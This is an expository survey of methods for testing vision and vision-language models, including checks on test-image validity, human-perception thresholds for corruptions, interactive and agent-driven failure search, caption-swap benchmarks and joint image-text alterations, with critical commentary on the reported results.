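Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, tried reconstruction error on images from a company that wanted to test whether its fault detector would work in Canada. The company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to photographs of South Korean power equipment. Only 54.2% of the altered images were valid, and reconstruction error was useless for filtering out the rest because its correlation with validity was 0.02. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's design, which they took from earlier studies, was wrong for these images.

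### Setting the limit by what people can see

Another approach is to limit how much an image may change. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by experiment and allow only changes that do not affect people's answers.

A limit on the operator's settings would not work well, because the same setting affects different images differently. Brightening makes a dark photograph easier to read and a bright one harder. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the image. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how much of the visual information in the original x survives in the altered image x′. Their measure of visual change is

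- Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if people could not see the change, or if it improves the image (VIF above 1);
- Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

One score measures the loss of visual information, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. A second score, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether a change counts as visible.

Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs for each of eight operators, covering the whole range of Δᵥ. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant had to say whether it showed a car. About 2,000 people took part. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

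Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δᵥ, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where people's performance dropped significantly. This gives two thresholds, t_c and t_p. People are as accurate as on the originals up to t_c, and up to t_p they repeat the answer they gave for the original as often as they do when the change is tiny. A smaller experiment covered four operators on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

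| Operator | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| RGB (colour change) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

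Each threshold sets the range of a requirement on the model:

- **Correctness preservation:** the model's accuracy on altered images with Δᵥ ≤ t_c must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction preservation:** the share of labels that stay the same when Δᵥ ≤ t_p must be at least the share that stay the same under the smallest changes (the lowest 5% of Δᵥ).

For frost, a tester adds artificial ice crystals to photographs and keeps the results with Δᵥ up to 0.84. If the model detects cars with 99% accuracy in the originals but 97% in the frosted images, it fails the first requirement. To test the second requirement, the tester keeps images with Δᵥ up to 0.91 and compares the model's labels before and after frost is added, so the correct labels aren't needed. If the faintest frost leaves 99.5% of the model's labels unchanged, that percentage must hold across the whole range.

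Hu and colleagues require 95% confidence that the model meets the target, so a model exactly as accurate on frosted images as on clear ones would fail 95% of the time. None of the 13 classifiers they tested satisfied the requirements at that confidence level.

The thresholds are reported to two decimal places but are less certain than that. They mark the point where a drop becomes detectable, and an experiment with more people would detect smaller drops and so tend to give lower limits. The results for contrast look erratic, since t_p is far below t_c on ImageNet and far above it on CIFAR-10. Deciding whether a picture contains a car is also easy, and people who can still see a car through heavy frost may be unable to tell its make, so a classifier of car models would need its own experiment. Hu and colleagues limit each threshold to one task, one kind of image and one operator. For frost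 at a visual change of 0.8, for example, the ImageNet threshold would allow a test that the CIFAR-10 threshold would rule out.

Running a new experiment for every operator would be expensive. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 14 operators and 16 categories, with 7,718 participants. People's accuracy declined in much the same way across four types of noise, and also across five types of blur, so a tester can reuse results within each group. Shen and colleagues suggest checking whether two operators belong in the same group by asking people if they can tell the two apart. This takes about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for the full experiment.

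They also checked how much of the range of Δᵥ ImageNet-C covers. ImageNet-C is the standard test set of corrupted photographs, and for nine of its operators, the five fixed strengths covered only 33 to 59% of the range. A tester who relies on such fixed strengths may miss both mild changes and severe ones that people can still cope with.

### Could the same measure set limits for patches?

VIF is designed for changes that weaken the signal locally or add noise to it, such as blurring a patch. Blacking out a patch arguably fits too, as a total loss of signal in one place, but VIF takes no account of whether the patch showed a face or sky.

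Δᵥ does not suit rotated and shuffled patches. VIF compares the two images place by place, so after a shuffle it would compare, say, an ear with a piece of grass and measure hardly any shared information. Δᵥ would be close to 1 even for a 3 by 3 grid, where Burgert and colleagues found that people kept 96.5% of their accuracy. A mirrored photograph would also have a high Δᵥ, although nothing in it is harder to see. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for other measures for geometric changes.

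The experiment can also be run without VIF. A tester could show people images with 10%, 20%, 30% or more of the patches rotated, and find the share at which people's accuracy drops. A shuffle test would vary the number of pieces instead. This approach goes back to limiting the operator's settings, which has the drawback that Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid, because a stone wall stays recognisable after far more shuffling than a teapot does. Separate limits for groups of similar classes would reduce the problem but require more participants.

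Even for changes that suit it, Δᵥ works better for setting a limit for a whole test than for judging single images. Ghobari and colleagues found that the correlation between VIF and people's judgements was 0.70 for the power equipment but only 0.15 for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they used Hu and colleagues' own data and counted an image as valid if people gave it the same label as the original.

Combining VIF, reconstruction error and eleven other measures in a small classifier, with a person labelling the images it was unsure about, gave better results. This reached 96% accuracy after people had labelled 19.5% of the power equipment images, or 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Those accuracies include the images that people labelled. On the rest, the classifier was wrong about 5% of the time for the power equipment and 8% for CIFAR-10. It also needed reliable labels to learn from. Two trained labellers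 disagreed on about 13% of the power equipment images, and only the company's experts could tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked under the snow.

### Using another model as the judge

Newer test generators often use a second vision model to check directly whether the image still shows the labelled object, which reconstruction error cannot do. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) generates pictures from increasingly odd captions, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup. It keeps a picture only if OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from a text description, finds the labelled object in it.

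Seven people checked 699 pictures, and the detector agreed with them on 521, or 75%. It passed 79 pictures in which people did not see the object and rejected 99 in which they did. Sivakumar and colleagues summarise the result as 84%, which they call recall in one place and precision in another. Only precision fits the counts, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector correctly rejected just one or two of the roughly 80 pictures without the object. If 84% is the precision, about 16% of the pictures that pass do not show what their label says, compared with about 26% before filtering. Filtering therefore helps, but even a perfect classifier would fail on many of the mislabelled pictures that remain.

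Pictures that lack the labelled object are probably more common in the finished test set than among all the pictures generated. For each source image, the program makes several pictures and keeps the one on which a weak classifier does worst, and a picture without the object is a likely choice. Some of the roughly 45% drop in accuracy that Sivakumar and colleagues report may therefore come from missing objects.

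*VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that take both images and text, has a more accurate filter. It keeps 82.7% of the altered images, and annotators found that 95.4% of those preserved the answer to the test question. The filter keeps 91.2% of all the images that preserve the answer, which implies that the answer had changed in about 13% of images before filtering, compared with under 5% after. The annotators also checked a sample of the failures reported by *VLTest*, deciding on the right answer before they saw the model's. They rejected between 5 and 11% of these failures, depending on the task and model. False alarms in the text and in other parts of the check contribute to this figure, but it is also consistent with changed answers being concentrated among the failures.

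If the judge makes the same mistakes as the tested model, the filter removes the hardest fair tests and the model looks better than it is. In one of Sivakumar and colleagues' examples, the detector rejected a picture because the dragonfly was hard to see against a turtle. A person might still find it, which would make the picture a good test. The same risk applies to general vision-language models used as judges, which Chen and colleagues did not trust to identify the features of dog breeds. One way to look for this effect would be to run the tested classifiers on the 99 pictures that OWL-ViT wrongly rejected and compare their failure rate with the rate on the pictures that passed and do show the object.

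## How do people and AI agents direct the search for failures?

A tester who can check that an image is a fair test must still decide which images to try. Gao and colleagues object that Vision Checklist and similar methods use a fixed list of alterations, so they find only the kinds of failure that the list's author thought of. For example, ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, tends to label bananas on a kitchen countertop "microwave", even when no microwave is in sight. Patch operators would never reveal this, and replacing backgrounds would reveal it only if kitchens were on the list of backgrounds.

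### AdaVision

AdaVision, a program by Gao and colleagues, lets a person search for failures among real images. The search starts from a topic, which is a slice described in a few words, such as "stop sign". It then repeats four steps.

1. **Retrieve.** CLIP turns the topic into an embedding. The program fetches the images with the nearest embeddings from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web.
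2. **Label.** The program runs the tested model on these images, and the user marks a few results as pass, fail or off-topic. An image is off-topic if it doesn't show the topic or is unrealistic for the intended application.
3. **Mix.** The program picks up to three of the labelled images, favouring failures, and combines their embeddings using random weights. It then makes a new query that lies between this combination and the topic's own embedding.
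4. **Sort.** A small classifier, trained on the user's labels in under a second, predicts which of the newly retrieved images are failures and puts them first. Another moves likely off-topic images to the end. The user corrects the predictions, and the program returns to the third step.

Gao and colleagues give each labelled image a weight of 1 − ys, where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the model's confidence. Suppose the user has labelled a failure at 90% confidence, a failure at 40% and a pass at 90%. Their weights are 1.9, 1.4 and 0.1, so the program picks them with probabilities of 56%, 41% and 3%. If q_i is the combined embedding of the chosen images, q_t the embedding of the topic and θ the angle between them, the new query is

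q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] q_i + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] q_t,

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the program looks only for images like the earlier failures, and at λ = 1, only for images that match the words. Values in between find stop signs that resemble the ones the model missed. If those were partly covered in snow, the next batch will contain more snow, and the user can rename the topic "stop sign in snow".

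People can easily label images but struggle to think of new topics, so the language model GPT-3 suggests some. The program first fills in templates such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}". It then adds the topics that have already produced many failures and prompts GPT-3 for similar ones. Even if most suggestions are useless, they do little harm, because the user chooses which to follow.

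The images come from the web, so they have no black squares or generator traces for the model to react to. But the search depends on CLIP and LAION-5B, which cover everyday scenes well but are less suitable for medical or satellite images.

### Forty users

Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field to look for failures in three strong models of the time. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14 on bananas and brooms, which it labels correctly about 90% of the time on ImageNet. Another 16 tested whether Google's commercial object detector could find bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested the captioning model OFA-Huge on scenes in kitchens and schools. They defined failure strictly, counting ViT-H/14 as wrong only if it named something that was not in the picture.

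Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a simpler version that searched only by topic name. Rounds lasted 15 to 20 minutes. A topic counted as a bug once it reached eight or ten failures, and the person then moved on.

| | AdaVision | Search by topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Users who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Users who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

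Users also found nearly twice as many individual failures with AdaVision. The bug counts are better evidence of AdaVision's value, because a program that retrieves images similar to past failures can raise the number of failures by finding the same weakness repeatedly. The simpler version lacked adaptive retrieval, automatic labels and topic suggestions, so it's unclear from the study which of them helped most. In a separate experiment on 12 topics with 100 retrieved images each, adaptive retrieval alone found more failures than searching by name.

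The failures ranged from ViT-H/14 labelling witches on brooms "cauldron" to Google's detector missing stop signs and bicycles partly covered in snow. None of these counts is a failure rate, because measuring one would require new images of each topic.

### Comparison with Domino

Gao and colleagues collected such images to compare AdaVision with Domino, which clusters a model's errors and captions the clusters automatically. They used six classes (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle) and took five topics per class from each method. For each topic, they searched LAION-5B using the topic's name and labelled the first 50 images that fitted, excluding any that AdaVision's users had already seen. Of the two versions of Domino, one builds captions from templates and the other takes them from an image captioning model.

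| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a {class}" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The figures for Domino leave out captions that made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or didn't mention the class. The excluded captions made up 62% of those from templates and 33% of the others. As a result, the 8.6% covers only 11 topics, none about sandals. Even when a caption was sensible, ViT-H/14 could do well on new images that matched it. For example, it failed on only 10% of the new images matching "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

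The large gap may be due to how many images each method could draw on, rather than to people being better than algorithms at recognising patterns in errors. Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, and ViT-H/14 got about six of them wrong, so five clusters would contain about one error each. AdaVision's users could search five billion images. An automatic method with access to the same collection might have done much better.

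The way the topics were chosen also favours AdaVision. Gao and colleagues used the five topics with the most failures from a single session per class, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles. In the user study, 12 of 40 people found no bug, so six other sessions could have produced weaker topics. But the failure rates come from new images, so luck during the search can't explain why the rate was 28.5% for these topics and 1.3% for plain photographs.

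Some of the topics may not matter in practice. At least eight of the 30 are toys, ornaments, clip art or people flying on brooms. A company that makes kitchen robots would want to know about failures on bananas on countertops but could ignore those on people flying on brooms. Many of the topics also seem to be hard for classifiers in general, since ResNet-50 failed on them even more often than ViT-H/14, the model users tested to find them.

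### Repairing the failures

A list of failing topics also shows what to add to the training data. Gao and colleagues took 20 images from each of the 30 topics and fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on these 600, continuing its training briefly at a low learning rate. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same six classes. The table shows accuracy on images that neither copy was trained on.

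| Test images | Before | After 600 ordinary images | After 600 images of failing topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 failing topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other failing topics in the six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes in five other ImageNet-style test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

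Training on ordinary images, which requires no search for failures, reduced the error rate on the failing topics from 27.4% to 17.5%. Training on images of the failing topics reduced it to 8.8%, about half that rate. More than half of the 18.6-point gain would therefore have come without the search, but the search still made a large difference. The model also improved on topics that were not in the training images, such as bananas in fruit salad.

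Ordinary images may help so much because training on only six classes makes the model more likely to choose those classes. It would then recognise more bananas but might also label other things as bananas. The unchanged ImageNet score is weak evidence against this, since a loss of five points in 20 of the 1,000 classes would lower the average by only 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues therefore tested 19 contrasting topics, including microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons. Accuracy stayed at 91 to 92%, so the model had not simply started assigning other objects to the six classes.

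These results come from six classes, one large model and one round of repair. Gao and colleagues warn that smaller models may forget more of their earlier training. Repairing a detector or a captioning model would also take more work, because a "fail" label doesn't include the location of a bicycle or the correct caption.

### An agent that tests what a model relies on

In AdaVision, the user notices a pattern, tests it and refines it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. Its program, SAIA, looks for attributes that raise or lower a model's score for an object, such as the colour of a bus or the room around a vase. A model can rely on such an attribute before this has caused any known error.

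SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 that newer ones have long overtaken. The language model writes short Python programs that can

- run the tested model on any image and return its score;
- fetch the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores;
- generate an image from a text prompt, or edit an existing one;
- describe images, or summarise what several have in common.

In one run, SAIA tested a model that detects teddy bears. After some experiments, it concluded that the model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. To check this, the language model wrote ten prompts for teddy bears in such settings and ten for teddy bears elsewhere, and an image generator made pictures from the prompts. But some classroom pictures scored low, and pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis and began another round. It can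 run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take 10 to 20 minutes each.

To test whether such explanations are correct, Li and colleagues built 130 models that each rely on a known attribute. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. For example, a "bird" detector that relies on beaches gives its normal score to birds on beaches and a lower score to all other birds. The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 generated images that the model scores high or low as the explanation predicts.

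SAIA's predictiveness score rose over the rounds and ended well above that of a similar agent without the self-check. This comparison favours SAIA, because its self-check is almost the same as the test used for scoring, and SAIA keeps revising its explanation until it passes. SAIA also won a fairer comparison, in which Li and colleagues ran the simpler agent ten times independently and kept the most predictive explanation. However, when GPT-4 judged which explanation was closer to the truth, it chose SAIA's only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

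Li and colleagues also built ten models that rely on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that needed both at once, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. The simpler agent never found both. For example, one detector responded to benches that were either wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that it responded most strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings. Either attribute alone gives a high score in such a model, so an agent that finds one has little reason to keep looking.

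SAIA is also still partly limited by a fixed list. Its instructions specify four kinds of bias to look for: context, demographics, technical conditions such as lighting, and spurious correlations. Most of the attributes in the 130 models fall into the first two, so the benchmark can't show whether SAIA would find something its designers hadn't anticipated. It scored lower on models with unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that favours men, probably because the language model's prior associations influence its guesses.

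*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), co-written by some of SAIA's creators, gives another reason for caution. The team built an agent that works out what individual parts of a language model do. The agent ran its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per part, but did only about as well as a language model that saw a fixed set of results and answered once. It could also guess some published findings without relying on the experiments. The task differs from SAIA's, but the result suggests that letting an agent choose its own experiments may not improve its conclusions.

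### From generated to real pictures

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, then checked the findings on real photographs with and without the attribute. The two models' scores are on different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model, object and attribute | Generated images: with, without | Real photographs: with, without |
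|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8: pedestrian, at a crosswalk | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |
| YOLOv8: cyclist, from behind or at an angle | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| CLIP: scientist, in a traditional laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| CLIP: teacher, in a classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |

The result for pedestrians is the most worrying, because people also cross roads where there is no crosswalk. But real photographs with and without crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as the distance to the pedestrian. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a stronger test. CLIP's use of classrooms to recognise teachers is easier to defend. A teacher outside a classroom often looks like anyone else, so a person would rely on the setting too. Li and colleagues let the user decide which kinds of reliance are harmful.

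### Hypotheses from knowledge and from mistakes

Newer systems differ mainly in where their hypotheses come from. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model to list conditions that might make an object hard to detect, and adds patterns taken from captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, and the program keeps the hypotheses for which errors become more common as the fit improves.

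This method had a precision at 10 of 0.73 on weak slices that experts had defined for object detectors, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached 0.62 and those from the data alone reached 0.21, so most of the performance came from what the language model already knew about difficult images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete and that human reasoning is still needed.

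Their repair experiment resembles Gao and colleagues' AdaVision experiment, but here ordinary images account for only a small part of the gain. Fine-tuning a detector on ordinary bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person, a slice the method had found, raised it to 33.6.

A search guided by past failures can also get stuck on one weakness. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a system in which a stronger model tests a smaller vision-language model and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses. It chooses images from source s with probability

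pₛ ∝ ε/|S| + (1 − ε)r̂ₛ,

where |S| is the number of sources, r̂ₛ is the failure rate so far and ε is 0.35. With four sources whose failure rates are 40%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the worst would supply about 43% of the images and each of the others 19%. Over several rounds, the system rewrote all its starting hypotheses and found failures in categories that none of them covered, such as refusals to answer.

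*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a program that draws hypotheses from a model's mistakes and uses them to repair the model. The program compares captions of images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about with captions of those the model is most confident about. It turns differences in context, such as more water in the background, into hypotheses. It tests each hypothesis by editing images and measuring how much the model's score changes, then retrains the model on edited images with their original labels.

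The measured change can mislead because the program starts from images with unusually high or low confidence, and almost any large edit will shift those scores. Alavi therefore added placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. The program wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos when it used small pixel changes as the standard of comparison, and none when it used placebos as the standard.

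The edits were a bigger problem. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% after ordinary training. It rose to 93.5% when the program could use exact background swaps, but only to 80.0% when a generative model made the edits. The generated edits hardly ever damaged the object, but across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits actually changed the type of background. A validator therefore has to confirm both that the label is still correct and that the intended change took place.

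Even a successful repair can make a model worse on some images. In a simplified model of a classifier, Alavi adds up the evidence for the right answer:

M = core + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts,

and the answer is right if M is above zero. Suppose the shape of a bird counts for 3, the background for 2 and a watermark for 4. If the background is helpful and the watermark misleading, M = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. After retraining to ignore backgrounds, M = 3 − 4 = −1, and it is wrong.

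Alavi found the same effect in a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks. Teaching it to ignore backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Teaching it to ignore both backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Testers should therefore rerun both the tests the model failed and those it used to pass after each repair.

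## How does the method change for models that take images and text?

A vision-language model either scores how well an image matches a text, such as a caption, or writes an answer to a question about the image. A tester can therefore alter the text as well as the image, and often has no fixed list of labels to check the output against.

The image operators still work. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) blurs, crops, rotates and lowers the contrast of pictures that accompany chemistry and mathematics questions. But whether an alteration preserves the right answer now depends on the question. Cropping the edge of a photograph of a bear probably won't change the answer to "What animal is this?", but it may change the answer to "How many trees are there?"

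### Captions with one element replaced

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *VL-CheckList*, adapted CheckList to models that score captions. They arrange the tests in a tree with three main branches:

- **objects**, subdivided by their size in the picture and their distance from its centre;
- **attributes**, subdivided into colour, material, size, state and action;
- **relations** between two objects, either spatial ("on", "under") or actions ("catch", "eat").

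Each test case has an image, a true caption and a false caption that differs from it in one element. The model passes if

p(true caption | image) > p(false caption | image).

This is a directional test, because replacing a correct word with a wrong one should lower the score. Guessing gives 50%.

For a photograph captioned "A black bear is holding a stick", the program can change the attribute ("black" to "red"), the object ("a stick" to "an apple") or the relation ("holding" to "throwing"). If the model scores the true caption 0.80 and these false ones 0.35, 0.20 and 0.85, it passes the attribute and object tests but fails the relation test, because it scores "throwing" above the true caption. The replacement has to make the caption false, so "branch" could not replace "stick". Zhao and colleagues corrected some unsuitable captions by hand.

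Seven models of the time scored 78 to 86% on objects, 61 to 80% on attributes and 58 to 69% on relations. CLIP recognised 89% of large objects but 76% of small ones. It scored highest of the seven on actions, at 74%, but got 49% on spatial relations, no better than guessing.

### Odd wording gives the answer away

Swapping words by template produces captions such as "Sheep is hardwood" and "The bush speaking in the garden", which anyone can reject without the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this problem with Vera, a language model that rates how plausible a statement is. Vera received only the captions, not the images, and chose the more plausible one.

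| Branch of VL-CheckList | Vera, without the image | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Attributes | 74.0% | 70.4% |
| Relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image. A low score is still informative, because if CLIP does no better than chance on spatial relations, it is not using either the image or the wording well.

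Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement in three steps. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions, and people removed any that were true of the image. A program then balanced the rest. For each pair it computed

g = M(true caption) − M(false caption),

where M is Vera's plausibility score, and kept as many pairs with a gap of g as with a gap of −g. If 300 pairs favour the true caption by 0.2 and 100 favour the false one by 0.2, it keeps 100 of each. It balanced a grammar score at the same time. On the finished set, Vera scores 49 to 50%.

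On the repaired captions, models still did best on objects and worst on relations, as Zhao and colleagues had found. The best CLIP models recognised 97% of replaced objects, 88% of replaced attributes and 75% of replaced relations, while people scored 97 to 100%. On template captions with replaced words, CLIP scored 77% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95% after training to reject such captions. On the repaired captions, the corresponding scores were 85% and 88%, so most of the gain on template captions probably came from learning to spot odd wording.

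### Checking free-form answers inside a car

Models that write their own answers are harder to test because many different sentences can be correct. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an intensified form of the oracle problem. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tried two ways around it on models that describe the inside of a car from a camera image, including two prototypes from BMW. A program renders each scene from a list of features, such as luggage, a child seat and the driver's seat belt, so the researchers know the right answers in advance.

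One way is to restrict the answers. The prompt lists the questions and the permitted replies, and the program computes

F = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{answer i is right}.

The weight wᵢ is 0.10 for eight features, including the seat belt and the presence of a child, and 0.05 for four less important ones, such as the driver's expression. The weights add up to 1, so a model that gets only the belt and the expression wrong scores 0.85. In the main analysis, a scene counts as a failure if any answer is wrong.

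The other way is to let the model write a caption and compare it with a reference. The program creates the reference by filling in a template, producing sentences such as "The driver is not wearing a safety belt", then measures how similar the two captions are in wording and meaning. The failure rate depends heavily on the similarity threshold the tester sets. In the guided search, GPT-5-Chat failed on 88% of scenes at a threshold of 0.7, 36% at 0.6 and 3.5% at 0.5. Similarity is also a poor measure of truth, since a caption that wrongly describes the belt as fastened may differ from the reference by a single word. It would be safer to extract the individual claims from the caption and check each against the scene.

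Sorokin and Friedl use a genetic algorithm to find failures. It starts with random scenes and favours those with low scores and those unlike earlier ones. It makes new scenes by combining two of the favoured scenes or changing one feature, such as unfastening the belt. The table compares failure rates for this search and for random scenes.

| Model | Any wrong answer: search, random | Score threshold of 0.8: search, random |
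|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2%, 71.7% | 10.5%, 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0%, 38.2% | 15.2%, 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5%, 37.2% | 20.8%, 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7%, 30.0% | 14.2%, 2.3% |

Sorokin and Friedl report that their search finds up to ten times as many failures as random testing, but that figure is for Gemini at the 0.8 threshold. When any wrong answer counts as a failure, the search at most doubles the failure rate. The definition also changes how the models rank. GPT-5-Chat has the highest failure rate in the search when any wrong answer counts and the lowest at the 0.8 threshold. Its most common error was calling a happy driver serious, which carries a penalty of only 0.05.

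### Do the rendered failures occur in a real car?

Sorokin and Friedl recreated 53 scenes in a real vehicle, with three participants and a baby doll, and ran the lighter BMW prototype on the original and recreated scenes. Three annotators confirmed that each pair showed the same situation. The prototype's results matched on 89% of the features compared.

The 89% agreement counts every feature that the prototype got right in both versions or wrong in both, and the scenes came from passing as well as failing tests, so it doesn't show how many failures recurred. If the prototype had misread 8% of the features in the rendered scenes and a different 3% in the real ones, agreement would also be 89%, even though no errors had recurred. A better measure would be the share of errors on rendered scenes that the prototype repeated on the real ones.

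The 89% shows that the renderings are a reasonable stand-in overall. Results for the driver's gender, expression and phone disagreed in only about 2% of cases. They disagreed more often for luggage in the back and for a belt worn over a black shirt, perhaps because a black belt is harder to see in a rendering. Transferring the style of a real picture to the renderings made them look more like photographs and raised agreement by 2.6%. Sorokin and Friedl also tried generative image editors, but these sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera, which would have changed the right answers.

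### Changing the image and the text together

A model may answer correctly when only the image is altered or only the question is reworded, yet fail when both are changed. *VLTest* presents a program that searches for these joint failures, starting from an image and a text that the model handles correctly.

1. **Alter the image.** An autoencoder turns the picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes. The program replaces the 15 most frequent codes with others wherever they occur and decodes the result.
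2. **Alter the text.** One language model paraphrases the text and another suggests substitutes for single words. The program keeps a version only if it and the original imply each other.
3. **Test each change alone.** The model sees up to 500 altered images with the original text, and up to 500 altered texts with the original image.
4. **Combine them.** The program tests up to 1,000 pairs, beginning with those whose two halves both passed.

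Every joint failure therefore comes with three inputs that the model got right. In this example, the model had to say whether the caption matched the picture:

| | "Two women play tennis on a blue court" | "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Match | Match |
| Court in a different shade and texture | Match | No match |

The original image goes through the autoencoder too, so all four inputs share any loss of detail.

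The expectation is an invariance with a condition attached. If s₀ is the original input, s the altered one, A the set of right answers and f the model, then

A(s) = A(s₀) ⇒ f(s) ∈ A(s₀).

A is a set because a question can have several acceptable answers. A second vision-language model acts as judge. It first checks whether the original answer still holds for the altered input, without access to the tested model's reply. It then checks whether the reply is wrong, so a correct synonym doesn't count as a failure. The judge has to check the combined input separately, because two changes that each leave the right answer the same can alter it together. This happened in 8.3% of the apparent joint failures, and 77.5% remained after all checks.

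On six combinations of task and specialised model, the program found 91 to 197 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 combined tests. On four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found 112 to 250. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program selects which pairs to test. They also can't be used to rank the models, because each model's tests started from the inputs that model got right.

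Most joint failures also turn out to be less special than they sound. Let η be the model's margin, the log-probability of the best right answer minus that of the wrong answer it eventually gives. If the two changes act independently, the margin after both should be

η(both) = η(image only) + η(text only) − η(original).

Suppose the original margin is 3.0, the new image alone lowers it to 1.4, and the new text alone lowers it to 1.2. If the two effects simply add, the predicted margin for the combination is 1.4 + 1.2 − 3.0 = −0.4, so the model should fail even without any interaction between the changes. For the specialised models, this addition predicted 83.5% of the joint failures that could be scored, and the other 16.5% depended on the particular combination. The predictable failures are still real, since people do rephrase questions and photograph things in different light.

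### The same question, a different answer

An ordinary classifier always gives the same label for the same image, but many vision-language models generate their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Turning the randomness down as far as the provider allows doesn't always remove it. In the experiments with *VLTest*, the two commercial models' answers still varied for 2.3 to 4.7% of the starting inputs, or one or two out of about 40.

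A search makes this worse because it also collects accidental failures. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 10% of runs, whatever the wording. Of 1,000 harmless variants, about 100 will look like failures. If the tester reruns each of those 100 variants five times and keeps only those with at least three wrong answers, about one will remain. VLTest used this rule for the commercial models, repeating the original input as well as the altered ones.

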